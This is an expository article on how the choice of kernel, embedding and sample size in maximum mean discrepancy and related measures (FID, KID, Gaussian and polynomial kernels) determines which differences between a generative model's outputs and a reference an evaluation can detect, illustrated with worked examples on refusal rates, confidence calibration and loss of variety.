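# How the choice of similarity measure decides which model errors an evaluation can detect

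## What it means to compare a model's outputs with a reference as distributions

A distribution-level evaluation compares many outputs of a generative model, taken together, with many samples from a reference, such as human writing, real photographs or an earlier version of the same model. In most evaluations of language models and image generators, by contrast, a human or automatic grader marks one output at a time, and the evaluator averages the marks. Statisticians call the distribution-level task the two-sample problem, and it is older than generative AI. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) set out the central method in this subject partly for biologists who wanted to know whether measurements from two laboratories were similar enough to analyse together.

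Comparing distributions suits generative models because they produce outputs by random sampling. A language model will usually write two different texts if it receives the same prompt twice. For each prompt, it has a probability distribution over possible texts. Each text it writes is one draw from that distribution, and a collection of draws is a sample. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, explain why auditors can't reliably test the effect of changing a prompt by the common shortcut of comparing one answer from before the change with one from after. Any difference may be due to chance, since two answers to the unchanged prompt would usually have differed too.

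### Errors visible only across many outputs

Loss of variety is the clearest example of an error that grading outputs one at a time can miss. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers, whereas 31% of people in an older survey gave it as their first answer. Oak is always a correct answer, so a grader who marks each reply separately has no reason to deduct points. The same problem occurs in longer texts. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found the word "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Someone who read only one of these poems would not know how common its wording was. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how variety can be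 lost during reinforcement learning, when a model settles on a narrow set of outputs that all score well. The reward rises and each output passes, so per-output metrics don't reveal the loss.

Similarly, if a model's refusal rate on a set of requests falls from 90% to 80%, no single response reveals the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists refusal policy among the parts of a deployed system that can drift.

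Rare cases are harder to evaluate. A rare failure is visible in the output that contains it, but that output doesn't show how often the failure occurs, and a small batch may miss it. A model can also leave out rare things that it should produce. In *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays*, Tam and Engelhardt (2025) are concerned that synthetic images may each look real to radiologists while the set lacks the unusual pathologies found in patients. They add that people are good at judging the realism of one image but poor at judging whether a whole collection has the right spread.

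Finally, two parts of an answer can stop being correlated while each keeps its usual frequency. Suppose a model answers quiz questions and says whether it is sure. In the reference, half the answers are correct, half are marked "sure", and 90% of the sure answers are correct. In the new model, half are still correct and half are still marked "sure", but only 50% of the sure answers are correct. A single confident mistake could have come from either model, so detecting the change requires measuring how often sure answers are correct across many answers.

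### Reference, embedding and kernel

The reference is the collection of outputs, or the distribution they were drawn from, that the evaluator compares the model with. For a language model behind a paid interface, the natural reference is often an earlier sample from the same interface. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 such services hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. If a developer has published a model's weights, the reference can be text generated from those weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this kind of reference to check whether companies were serving the model they advertised.

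A badly chosen reference can make an ordinary result look alarming. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues reported that language models repeat themselves and one another, based partly on how many pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity score above 0.8. Their reference was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median score of about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used a stricter reference, pairs that answer the same prompt but express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts.

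Human answers depend on who was asked, so they are not a neutral standard. When asked for a country, 66% of the American undergraduates in Parikh's comparison data named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, which is a large difference from the reference but hardly an error.

Texts and images have no built-in measure of distance, so the evaluator usually converts each output into numbers first. An embedding is a function, usually a pretrained neural network, that turns an output such as a sentence into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba and colleagues, whose method assumes such an embedding, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", two different strings that make the same recommendation. This assumption can fail. In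 a pilot for his census, Parikh measured how far apart models' free-form answers were in embedding space, and ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier because of its wordiness and formatting. When he limited its answers to one word, it fell in the more conformist half of the models.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two outputs are and equals an inner product of their features. An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A simple text kernel has one feature for each word in the dictionary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. The inner product counts the distinct words that two texts share. Two models in the poetry study, given the same prompt for a haiku about prison, began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". The kernel value for these lines is 3.

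In the medical example, the same kernel scores the opposite advice higher than the paraphrase. "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" shares three words with "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and five with "We do not suggest targeted radiation therapy". An evaluator can instead apply a kernel to embeddings. Cosine similarity, a common choice, is the inner product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one.

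### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel compares two outputs at a time. To compare two distributions, the evaluator can represent each one by the average of its features, a method that Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016) review in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two averages. With the word-counting kernel, a model's average feature is a list of how often each word appears in its texts, and MMD measures how far that list is from the reference's.

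The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition. Gretton and colleagues take a class of functions, fixed by the kernel, that assign a number to every output, and look for the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. That largest difference equals the distance between the average features. The maximizing function's value at an output t is proportional to the average similarity of t to the reference minus its average similarity to the model, so an evaluator can use it to see which kinds of output the model produces too often or too seldom.

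Nobody has to write out the features to compute MMD. Write μ for the average feature of the reference P and ν for that of the model Q. The squared distance between them is ⟨μ, μ⟩ + ⟨ν, ν⟩ − 2⟨μ, ν⟩, where the angle brackets stand for inner products. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and the kernel supplies those. Hence

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

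where E means an average over random draws, x and x′ are independent outputs from the reference, and y and y′ are independent outputs from the model. In words: take the average similarity within the reference, add the average similarity within the model, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

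In the refusal example, each response has one of two outcomes, refused or answered, and the kernel is 1 when two responses have the same outcome and 0 otherwise. The reference refuses 90% of the requests and the new model refuses 80%.

| Pair of responses | Probability of equal outcomes |
|---|---|
| Two from the reference | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Two from the new model | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| One from each | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |

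Squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. Gretton and colleagues show that, for a kernel of this kind, it can be computed more simply as the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

In practice the evaluator has m reference outputs and n model outputs, and replaces each average with an average over the pairs in hand:

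MMD² ≈ [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j, so they leave out the comparison of each output with itself. Self-comparisons always give full similarity, so including them pushes the estimate upward. For example, if 45 of 50 responses from the reference and 40 of 50 from the new model are refusals, the formula gives about 0.010, but it gives 0.020 with self-comparisons included. The second figure matches the true value only by coincidence, because the example uses round numbers. Over many repetitions, the estimate without self-comparisons is right on average, though it is sometimes negative.

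### Testing whether a difference is real

Two samples from the same model will almost never give an estimated distance of exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that the two distributions are identical, and the test rejects it when the measured distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The evaluator sets a limit in advance, often 5%, on the false alarm rate, which is the probability of rejecting when the distributions are the same. The test's power is the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ. Power depends on the particular difference and the sample size, and a test with high power against one change may have almost none against another.

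Evaluators usually estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce by shuffling the outputs. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "model" are arbitrary, and any other division of the pooled outputs was equally likely. The evaluator therefore splits the pooled outputs at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the distance, and repeats this B times. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where c is the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original one. Rauba and colleagues stress that the outputs themselves must be shuffled. Shuffling the similarity scores would be wrong, because scores that involve the same output are correlated.

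In the refusal example, the pool holds 85 refusals and 15 answers. About 26% of shuffles produce a gap of at least five refusals between the two groups, so the p-value is about 0.26 and a test at the 5% level does not reject the null hypothesis. The example assumes a real drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, but with 50 responses per model, the test would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it about 80% of the time would require a little over 200 responses from each model.

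A small p-value does not mean that two distributions differ by much, because with enough data a test will reject over a difference that matters to nobody. Tam and Engelhardt set formal testing aside for this reason, because synthetic X-rays always differ somehow from real ones and they want to know whether the differences affect clinically important features. The distance measures the size of the difference, but its units depend on the kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant. A value of 0.02 under one kernel and 0.2 under another may therefore describe the same gap, so the paper compares kernels by their power.

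### Where a difference can be lost

A difference between the model's outputs and the reference can be missing from the final score because the embedding discards it, the kernel or summary statistic does not capture it, or the sample is too small to reveal it.

If an embedding gives two texts the same list of numbers, no kernel applied to those numbers can distinguish the texts. The embedding in the refusal example is an extreme case, since it reduces a whole response to "refused" or "answered". With that embedding, a new model that still refuses 90% of the requests but insults the user each time would be at distance zero from the old one. Gao and colleagues make the same point about features that record only whether an answer passes an automatic check. Two models with equal accuracy can write quite different answers and have an MMD of zero.

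A kernel can miss a difference that the embedding preserves. In the quiz example, suppose we record whether each answer is sure and whether it is correct. A kernel that gives one point for agreement on sureness and one for agreement on correctness compares only the separate rates of sure and correct answers. Both rates are 50% in both models, so MMD is zero. A kernel that gives a point only when both properties agree compares the rates of the four combinations. These are 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% in the reference and 25% each in the new model, so squared MMD is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, eight times the value in the refusal example. The Fréchet distance, popular for images, can also miss differences because it uses only the means and covariances of the embeddings. Characteristic kernels avoid this loss because their MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but they cannot restore what the embedding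 has removed.

Finally, a finite sample can hide a difference between two distributions, whichever kernel is used. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that adapts easily to text. Suppose we store 10,000 outputs from a model and build a second "model" that only returns random items from the store. The second model has lost nearly all of the original's variety. Yet 100 draws from it will include no stored item twice about 60% of the time, and in that case they have the same distribution as 100 fresh draws from the original. A large enough store can make the difference arbitrarily unlikely to be detected.

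More data would eventually expose that store, because its items must start to repeat. The store is hard to detect, as is a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand responses, which a batch of 1,000 will miss about 37% of the time. A difference is undetectable when the measure assigns it a distance of zero, however many samples the evaluator draws. The broken link in the quiz model is undetectable under the kernel that scores sureness and correctness separately, but a kernel that scores them as a pair will detect it in a modest sample. When a test fails to reject, the evaluator cannot tell from the result which of the two situations applies. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret such a result only as the absence of a detectable shift under their chosen similarity function.

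## Choosing a kernel: which differences it can register at all

A kernel cannot detect differences that leave the average features unchanged, so an evaluator can work out, before collecting any outputs, which differences it will miss.

To compare kernels, suppose an embedding reduces each text to one number x, which measures how formal the text is. Distribution P puts half its mass on −1 and half on +1, so every text is either casual or formal. Distribution Q is the standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so most of its texts are near the middle. All the measures below are symmetric, so either distribution can be the reference. If P is the model, it has lost every register except two. Yet the distance between P and Q is zero under several widely used measures.

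### Characteristic and universal kernels

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average features. With any other kernel, as Muandet and colleagues explain, some different distributions have the same average features, and MMD cannot tell them apart. *Kernel Choice and Classifiability for RKHS Embeddings of Probability Distributions* proves that MMD corresponds to the best performance of a classifier built from the kernel, so only a characteristic kernel guarantees that such a classifier can separate any two different distributions.

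Many papers also use the term "universal kernel". A kernel k defines a family of functions made up of weighted sums of the functions k(·, x), for different outputs x, and the limits of those sums. The kernel is universal on a closed and bounded space if this family can approximate every continuous function as closely as we like. Every universal kernel is characteristic, because if two distributions differ, some continuous function has a different average under each. The family contains a function close enough to that one that its averages also differ, so MMD is positive.

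A characteristic kernel need not be universal. Suppose the kernel in the earlier refusal example uses a single feature, +1 for a refusal and −1 for an answer. The average feature is 0.8 for a model that refuses 90% of requests and 0.6 for one that refuses 80%. Every refusal rate gives a different average, so the kernel is characteristic for these two outcomes. It is not universal, because each function in its family takes opposite values on refusals and answers, so none comes close to the constant function 1.

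The choice of kernel matters when an evaluator compares average features by their angle instead of their distance. *Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators* (2024) defines a score as the cosine similarity of two average features and requires a form of universal kernel for it. If the only feature is whether the model refuses, averages of 0.8 and 0.6 point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 even though the refusal rates differ.

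*Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf, 2016) shows that a kernel is universal over a space of functions exactly when it is characteristic to the dual of that space. For continuous functions, the dual consists of all the measures that can be used to average them. These measures may have negative parts or a total mass other than one, so separating all of them is harder than separating only probability distributions. The distinction makes no difference for most kernels that evaluators use. Muandet and colleagues note that the two requirements are equivalent for continuous kernels that depend only on x − y and fade to zero as it grows.

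### Kernels that compare moments

The linear kernel k(x, y) = xᵀy uses the embedding itself as the list of features. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that its MMD is the distance between the two means. Our P and Q both have mean zero, so their MMD under this kernel is zero.

With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD also compares means, in this case the means of embeddings scaled to length one. Suppose a reference contains four kinds of answer in equal numbers, and their scaled embeddings form the corners of a square. A model that gives only two of the four, at opposite corners and equally often, has the same mean as the reference, so MMD is zero even though half the variety is missing.

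Polynomial kernels also compare higher moments. The nth moment of a distribution over numbers is the average of xⁿ, and for lists of numbers it also includes averages of products of different entries. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the MMD with the quadratic kernel (1 + xᵀy)² is zero exactly when the two distributions have the same means and covariances. This kernel can therefore detect the change in the earlier quiz example. If we code "sure" and "correct" as +1 and their opposites as −1, the average product of the two codes is 0.8 in the reference and 0 in the new model.

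In general, Muandet and colleagues show that the kernel (1 + xᵀy)ᵐ retains the moments up to order m and nothing beyond them. Here are the first six for our two distributions:

| Moment | P (−1 or +1) | Q (standard normal) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 1 | 15 |

For the cubic kernel, expand (1 + xy)³ = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³. Each term is a product of a power of x and the same power of y, so it contributes the squared gap between the corresponding moments:

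MMD² = 3(0 − 0)² + 3(1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 0.

The kernel (1 + xy)⁴ weights the first three moments differently, but they still contribute nothing. It also adds the term x⁴y⁴, so its squared MMD is (1 − 3)² = 4.

Raising the degree doesn't solve the problem in general. A distribution that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as the standard normal, so a kernel of degree 5 gives zero for the pair. With more points, suitably placed and weighted, a discrete distribution can match as many of the normal's moments as we like.

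High moments are also hard to estimate, because a few extreme values dominate them. For a standard normal variable, x⁴ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 9.8. The average of x⁴ over 100 draws is therefore typically off by about 1, which is half the gap we want to detect. Some distributions don't have these moments at all. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that a kernel must be bounded for every distribution to have an average feature, and polynomial kernels are not bounded.

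### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance is not an MMD, but it compares the same information as the quadratic kernel. The evaluator fits a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and measures how far apart the two fitted distributions are. If the means are m₁ and m₂ and the covariance matrices are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. For the one-number embedding in our example, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. P and Q both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the result is 0² + 0² = 0.

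The Fréchet distance between normal distributions is a proper distance, because the mean and covariance fully determine a normal distribution. The evaluator loses information by replacing the embeddings with fitted normal distributions. In our example, the normal distribution fitted to P is Q.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies the formula to features of Inception, an image classifier, and reports the squared value. These features are not normally distributed, since they are never negative and about 2% of their entries are typically exactly zero (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, *Demystifying MMD GANs*, 2018).

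### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed an alternative to FID, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features, usually 2,048. Unlike FID, it does not assume a normal distribution, and its estimate is right on average at any sample size. It also compares skewness, a third-moment property that FID ignores.

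The cubic kernel was chosen partly because it has no parameters to tune, and partly to make the evaluation differ from the training objective. The models being evaluated were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Some of the generators were trained against an MMD, mostly with characteristic kernels, so evaluating them with a polynomial kernel avoided correlations with that objective.

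With one feature, KID's kernel is (1 + xy)³, which compares only mean, variance and skewness. KID is therefore zero in the formality example, where P and Q have the same mean and variance and are both symmetric. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) reports KID for models that predict microscope images, and warns that because of this limitation, a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions cover the full range of the experimental images.

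Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, split KID into its parts:

MMD² = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

Here Δμ is the difference between the means, and ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences between the second and third moments. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is exact, and it shows that a change in covariance makes the true KID positive.

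A finite sample may still fail to reveal such a change. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski took real embeddings of music, audio and images, drew two separate samples of 780, and reduced the variety of one by shrinking it 10% toward its mean. KID's kernel detected the change in at most 6 of 20 runs in each of the five embedding spaces they tested, whereas a Gaussian kernel detected it every time. Both kernels detected a mean shift of comparable size in every run. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that coefficients, such as the additional factor of 1/d on the second moment, don't determine power alone. The size of the moments and the noise in the whole estimate also matter.

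*What FID Hides* (2026) surveys attempts to improve on FID. Several correct its bias in small samples or change the features, but still summarize each collection by its means and covariances. Among the newer alternatives, MIND compares the distributions along many one-dimensional directions, and ECS, by Tam and Engelhardt, uses a transform called the characteristic function. The same transform explains why some kernels can detect any difference between two distributions.

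### A Gaussian kernel on the same example

The Gaussian kernel of width σ is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 when two outputs coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With σ = 1, the three averages in the MMD formula are:

| Pair of texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two from P | (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.568 |
| Two from Q | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 |
| One from each | e^(−1/4)/√2 ≈ 0.551 |

Squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.044 using the unrounded averages. This is not comparable to the value of 4 from the fourth-degree kernel, which is in different units.

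Writing the kernel as e^(−x²/2) · e^(−y²/2) · e^(xy) and expanding the last factor in powers of xy gives the features that produce the 0.044. They are the powers 1, x, x², x³ and so on, each multiplied by e^(−x²/2) and a constant. The factor e^(−x²/2) keeps extreme values from dominating. Because of it, the features are also not plain moments, so P and Q can differ on the low powers. The average of e^(−x²/2) is 0.61 under P and 0.71 under Q. The average of x²e^(−x²/2) is 0.61 under P and 0.35 under Q. These two features account for about 97% of the squared MMD.

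The Gaussian kernel can also distinguish the three-point distribution from the standard normal, which a degree-5 kernel cannot do. The squared MMD between the two distributions under the Gaussian kernel is about 0.011.

### The Fourier criterion

Two examples do not prove that a Gaussian kernel registers every difference. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a criterion that settles the question for any bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel (one that depends only on x − y). Their argument breaks the kernel into waves and has four steps.

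The characteristic function of a distribution is a separate concept from a characteristic kernel, despite the similar name. For each frequency ω, it combines the averages of cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) into one complex number φ(ω). Two distributions with the same φ(ω) at every frequency are identical.

Next, a result called Bochner's theorem states that every kernel of this type is a mixture of cosine waves with weights that are never negative. For outputs described by a single number,

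k(x, y) = ∫ cos(ω(x − y)) dΛ(ω),

where Λ specifies how much weight each frequency receives. If outputs are lists of numbers, ω is a list too, and each wave has a direction as well as a frequency.

A single wave, cos(ω(x − y)), is a kernel with two features, cos(ωx) and sin(ωx), because it equals cos(ωx)cos(ωy) + sin(ωx)sin(ωy). Under this kernel, the squared MMD between P and Q is the squared difference between their average cosines plus the squared difference between their average sines. This sum equals |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|², where φ_P and φ_Q are the characteristic functions of P and Q.

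Finally, add up the waves:

MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω).

Squared MMD is thus a weighted sum, over all frequencies, of the squared gap between the two distributions' characteristic functions. If every band of frequencies has some weight, the sum is zero only when the characteristic functions match everywhere, which means the distributions are identical. If some band has no weight, two distributions can have characteristic functions that differ only in that band, and their MMD is then zero. The kernel is therefore characteristic exactly when every band has some weight.

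Isolated frequencies with zero weight do no harm. Characteristic functions are continuous, so two that differ at one frequency also differ at those nearby.

In the formality example, φ_P(ω) = cos ω and φ_Q(ω) = e^(−ω²/2). The weights of a Gaussian kernel of width 1 follow the standard normal curve.

| Frequency ω | φ_P | φ_Q | Squared gap | Weight | Weight × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
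| 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.00002 | 0.352 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | −0.416 | 0.135 | 0.304 | 0.054 | 0.0164 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 0.011 | 1.002 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | −0.654 | 0.0003 | 0.428 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Integrating the last column over all positive and negative frequencies gives 0.044 again. Low frequencies contribute almost nothing, because a characteristic function's behavior near zero depends on the low moments, which agree here. The gap there is only about ω⁴/12 and comes from the fourth moments. Most of the distance comes from frequencies around 2, where the gap is large and the kernel still gives them some weight.

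### Which kernels pass the criterion

Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are all characteristic on lists of numbers of any length, but their weights decline with frequency at different rates. A Gaussian kernel's weights fall off extremely fast. The weights of the one-dimensional Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|) are proportional to 1/(1 + ω²), so fine detail counts for more, and its squared MMD in the formality example is about 0.185. Matérn kernels have a parameter that adjusts their smoothness. At 1/2, the rough end of the usual range, the Matérn kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), which in one dimension is a Laplace kernel. As the parameter grows, the kernel approaches a Gaussian.

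Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that any nonzero kernel of this type that drops to exactly zero beyond some distance is characteristic. Such a kernel compares only nearby points, but the average similarities between them across the whole space are enough to identify a distribution. It can also save computation because most pairs of outputs have zero similarity.

The sinc kernel fails the criterion. The version sin(4(x − y))/(x − y) weights all frequencies from −4 to 4 equally and gives no weight to the rest. It therefore cannot distinguish the density q(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²), a central hump with long tails, from q(x)(1 + cos(5x)), which is also a valid density but has regular ripples. The characteristic function of q is zero outside the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying q by 1 + cos(5x) changes that function only between 4 and 6 and between −6 and −4. The kernel gives those frequencies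 no weight, so the MMD between the two densities is exactly zero.

The general proof uses the same approach. Sriperumbudur and colleagues start from a density with long tails and add a ripple whose frequencies all lie inside the band where the kernel has no weight. Because the tails are long, a small enough ripple never makes the density negative.

This weakness disappears if all the embeddings lie in a bounded region, as they do when each is scaled to length one. Muandet and colleagues explain that if the characteristic functions of two such distributions agree throughout a band, they agree everywhere. A sinc kernel can therefore separate any two different distributions of this kind. Polynomial kernels don't gain from this restriction, because different bounded distributions can still share their first few moments.

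A characteristic kernel gives any two different distributions a distance above zero, but that distance may be tiny. For the density with ripples and the one without, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.0000014, some 30,000 times smaller than in the formality example. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that characteristic kernels can assign arbitrarily small distances to distributions that differ substantially at high frequencies. A sample of ordinary size would not reveal the ripples with this kernel, although a narrower one would give them more weight.

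*M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, uses a Gaussian kernel averaged over several widths. It cites the kernel's characteristic property as its guarantee, but that guarantee covers only the differences that the embedding preserves.

### When a characteristic kernel is the wrong choice

An evaluator may want to ignore some differences. Suppose a developer deliberately shortens a model's answers and wants to know whether its refusal rate has also changed. With enough data, a test that applies a characteristic kernel to an embedding of the full text will report a difference because of length alone, whether or not the refusal rate has changed. The developer can instead use a kernel that compares only whether each answer is a refusal. This kernel cannot distinguish distributions with the same refusal rate, which is useful here because the evaluator has chosen to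 ignore their other differences.

Some tasks, such as learning to predict a label from a whole collection of data, don't require a characteristic kernel, meaning one that gives every distribution a unique average feature. For these tasks, Muandet and colleagues suggest thinking of the kernel as a filter on frequencies, because the frequencies it emphasizes can be a better guide to choosing a kernel than whether it is characteristic.

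A measure with a narrower scope can also need fewer samples. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested this by slightly rotating the embeddings around their mean, which keeps the mean and the total variance but changes the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With 780 samples on each side, a Gaussian kernel of the usual default width detected the rotation in at most 4 of 20 runs in each music and audio space. The Fréchet distance detected it in all 20 runs in two of those spaces, one for written music and one for audio. The Fréchet distance can't separate P from Q, as a characteristic kernel like the Gaussian can, but it compares covariances directly, and the rotation changes the covariance.

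Moment-based measures are also easier to interpret. An evaluator can report the three terms of KID separately and see whether a difference comes from the means, the second moments or the third moments. A single MMD from a Gaussian kernel does not provide this breakdown.

These advantages depend on knowing in advance which differences matter. An evaluator who chooses the Fréchet distance because it detects changes in covariance well will never find the collapse in the formality example. A characteristic kernel is safer when the possible errors are unknown, although it does not guarantee detection at a particular sample size. In another experiment, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of the largest cluster of embeddings and then restored the original mean. The default Gaussian kernel and the Fréchet distance both missed this change in most runs.

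An evaluator can also add two kernels. The squared MMD of the sum is the sum of the two squared MMDs, so it is zero only if both are zero. Adding a linear kernel to a characteristic one therefore gives extra weight to differences in the mean, and the MMD is still zero only when the two distributions are identical. Bińkowski and colleagues used this combination to train some of their image generators because they found it worked better than the characteristic kernel alone.

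## Kernel width, sample size and rare failures

An evaluator with a finite sample needs a distance larger than chance alone would likely produce, and a characteristic kernel does not guarantee a distance that large. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD.

### Differences at high frequency

The proof breaks the kernel into an infinite list of features φ₁, φ₂, … with weights λ₁, λ₂, … that shrink toward zero. Features late in the list typically oscillate quickly. The proof then adds a small multiple τ of one late feature φₗ to the reference density, with a correction that keeps the total probability at one. This changes the average of φₗ by about τ, however late the feature comes in the list. But the MMD between the original and altered distributions is only about τ√λₗ, so choosing a later feature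 makes the MMD arbitrarily small.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also give a simpler example. They add ripples to a density by multiplying it by 1 + α sin(νπx), then estimate the squared MMD between the original and rippled densities from 1,000 draws of each. The estimate falls toward zero as the ripples become finer, both for a Gaussian kernel and for a triangular kernel that falls linearly to zero. The triangular kernel is characteristic but gives no weight to certain isolated frequencies, and the estimate drops to almost nothing when the ripples are at one of those frequencies.

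A Gaussian kernel of width s gives every frequency a positive weight. Relative to frequency zero, the weight at frequency w is exp(−s²w²/2). With s = 1, the weight is 0.135 at w = 2 and 0.0000037 at w = 5. With s = 0.2, it is 0.92 at w = 2 and 0.61 at w = 5.

For example, suppose again that the embedding reduces each text to a formality score x. The reference scores follow the standard normal density q(x), and the model's scores follow q(x)(1 + sin 5x). The model's texts then bunch at evenly spaced levels of formality, with almost none in between. This is a large difference, because about 32% of the model's texts would have to change for the two distributions to match.

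With a kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is about 0.00007. With 100 texts from each side, chance would move the estimate by about 0.008 even if the distributions were identical, more than 100 times as much. With a kernel of width 0.2, chance moves the estimate by almost the same amount, but the squared MMD is 0.043. To have an even chance of detecting the ripples, a test needs roughly 20,000 texts from each side with the wider kernel and about 40 with the narrower one.

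### Very wide and very narrow kernels

When s is much larger than the distances between outputs, the Gaussian kernel is close to a straight line in the squared distance:

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2s²).

Putting this into the MMD formula gives

MMD² ≈ [2E‖x − y‖² − E‖x − x′‖² − E‖y − y′‖²]/(2s²).

Two independent draws from the same distribution have an average squared distance of twice its total variance. A draw from each distribution has an average squared distance equal to the sum of the two total variances plus ‖m₁ − m₂‖², where m₁ and m₂ are the means. The variances cancel, which leaves

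MMD² ≈ ‖m₁ − m₂‖²/s².

A very wide Gaussian kernel therefore compares only means, as the linear kernel does. Dividing by s² does not weaken a test for a difference in means, because the noise shrinks by the same factor.

At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel is close to 1 for near-duplicates and close to 0 for every other pair. If the sample contains no near-duplicates, the estimate is about zero whatever the two distributions are. A narrow kernel can still detect repetition, as with the model in the first section that only returned items from a store of 10,000.

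The table shows how kernel width affects squared MMD for two differences from a standard normal reference, the ripples above and a shift of the mean by 0.5. Squared MMD is on a different scale at each width, so each entry is squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate when both samples of 100 come from the reference. A test at the 5% level rejects when the estimate exceeds roughly two of these standard deviations.

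| Kernel width | Ripples | Mean shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 8.8 |

No kernel width in the table is best for both errors, because the widest of the four is best for detecting the mean shift but useless for detecting the ripples.

### The median rule

Evaluators usually avoid the extremes by setting the width to the median distance between all pairs of outputs in the pooled sample, which some divide by √2. Researchers use this rule throughout kernel methods, but Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) could not find a clear origin for it in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*. For a standard normal distribution the median distance is 0.95, so the rule would choose a kernel close to the one in the third row of the table. That kernel would detect the mean shift but miss the ripples.

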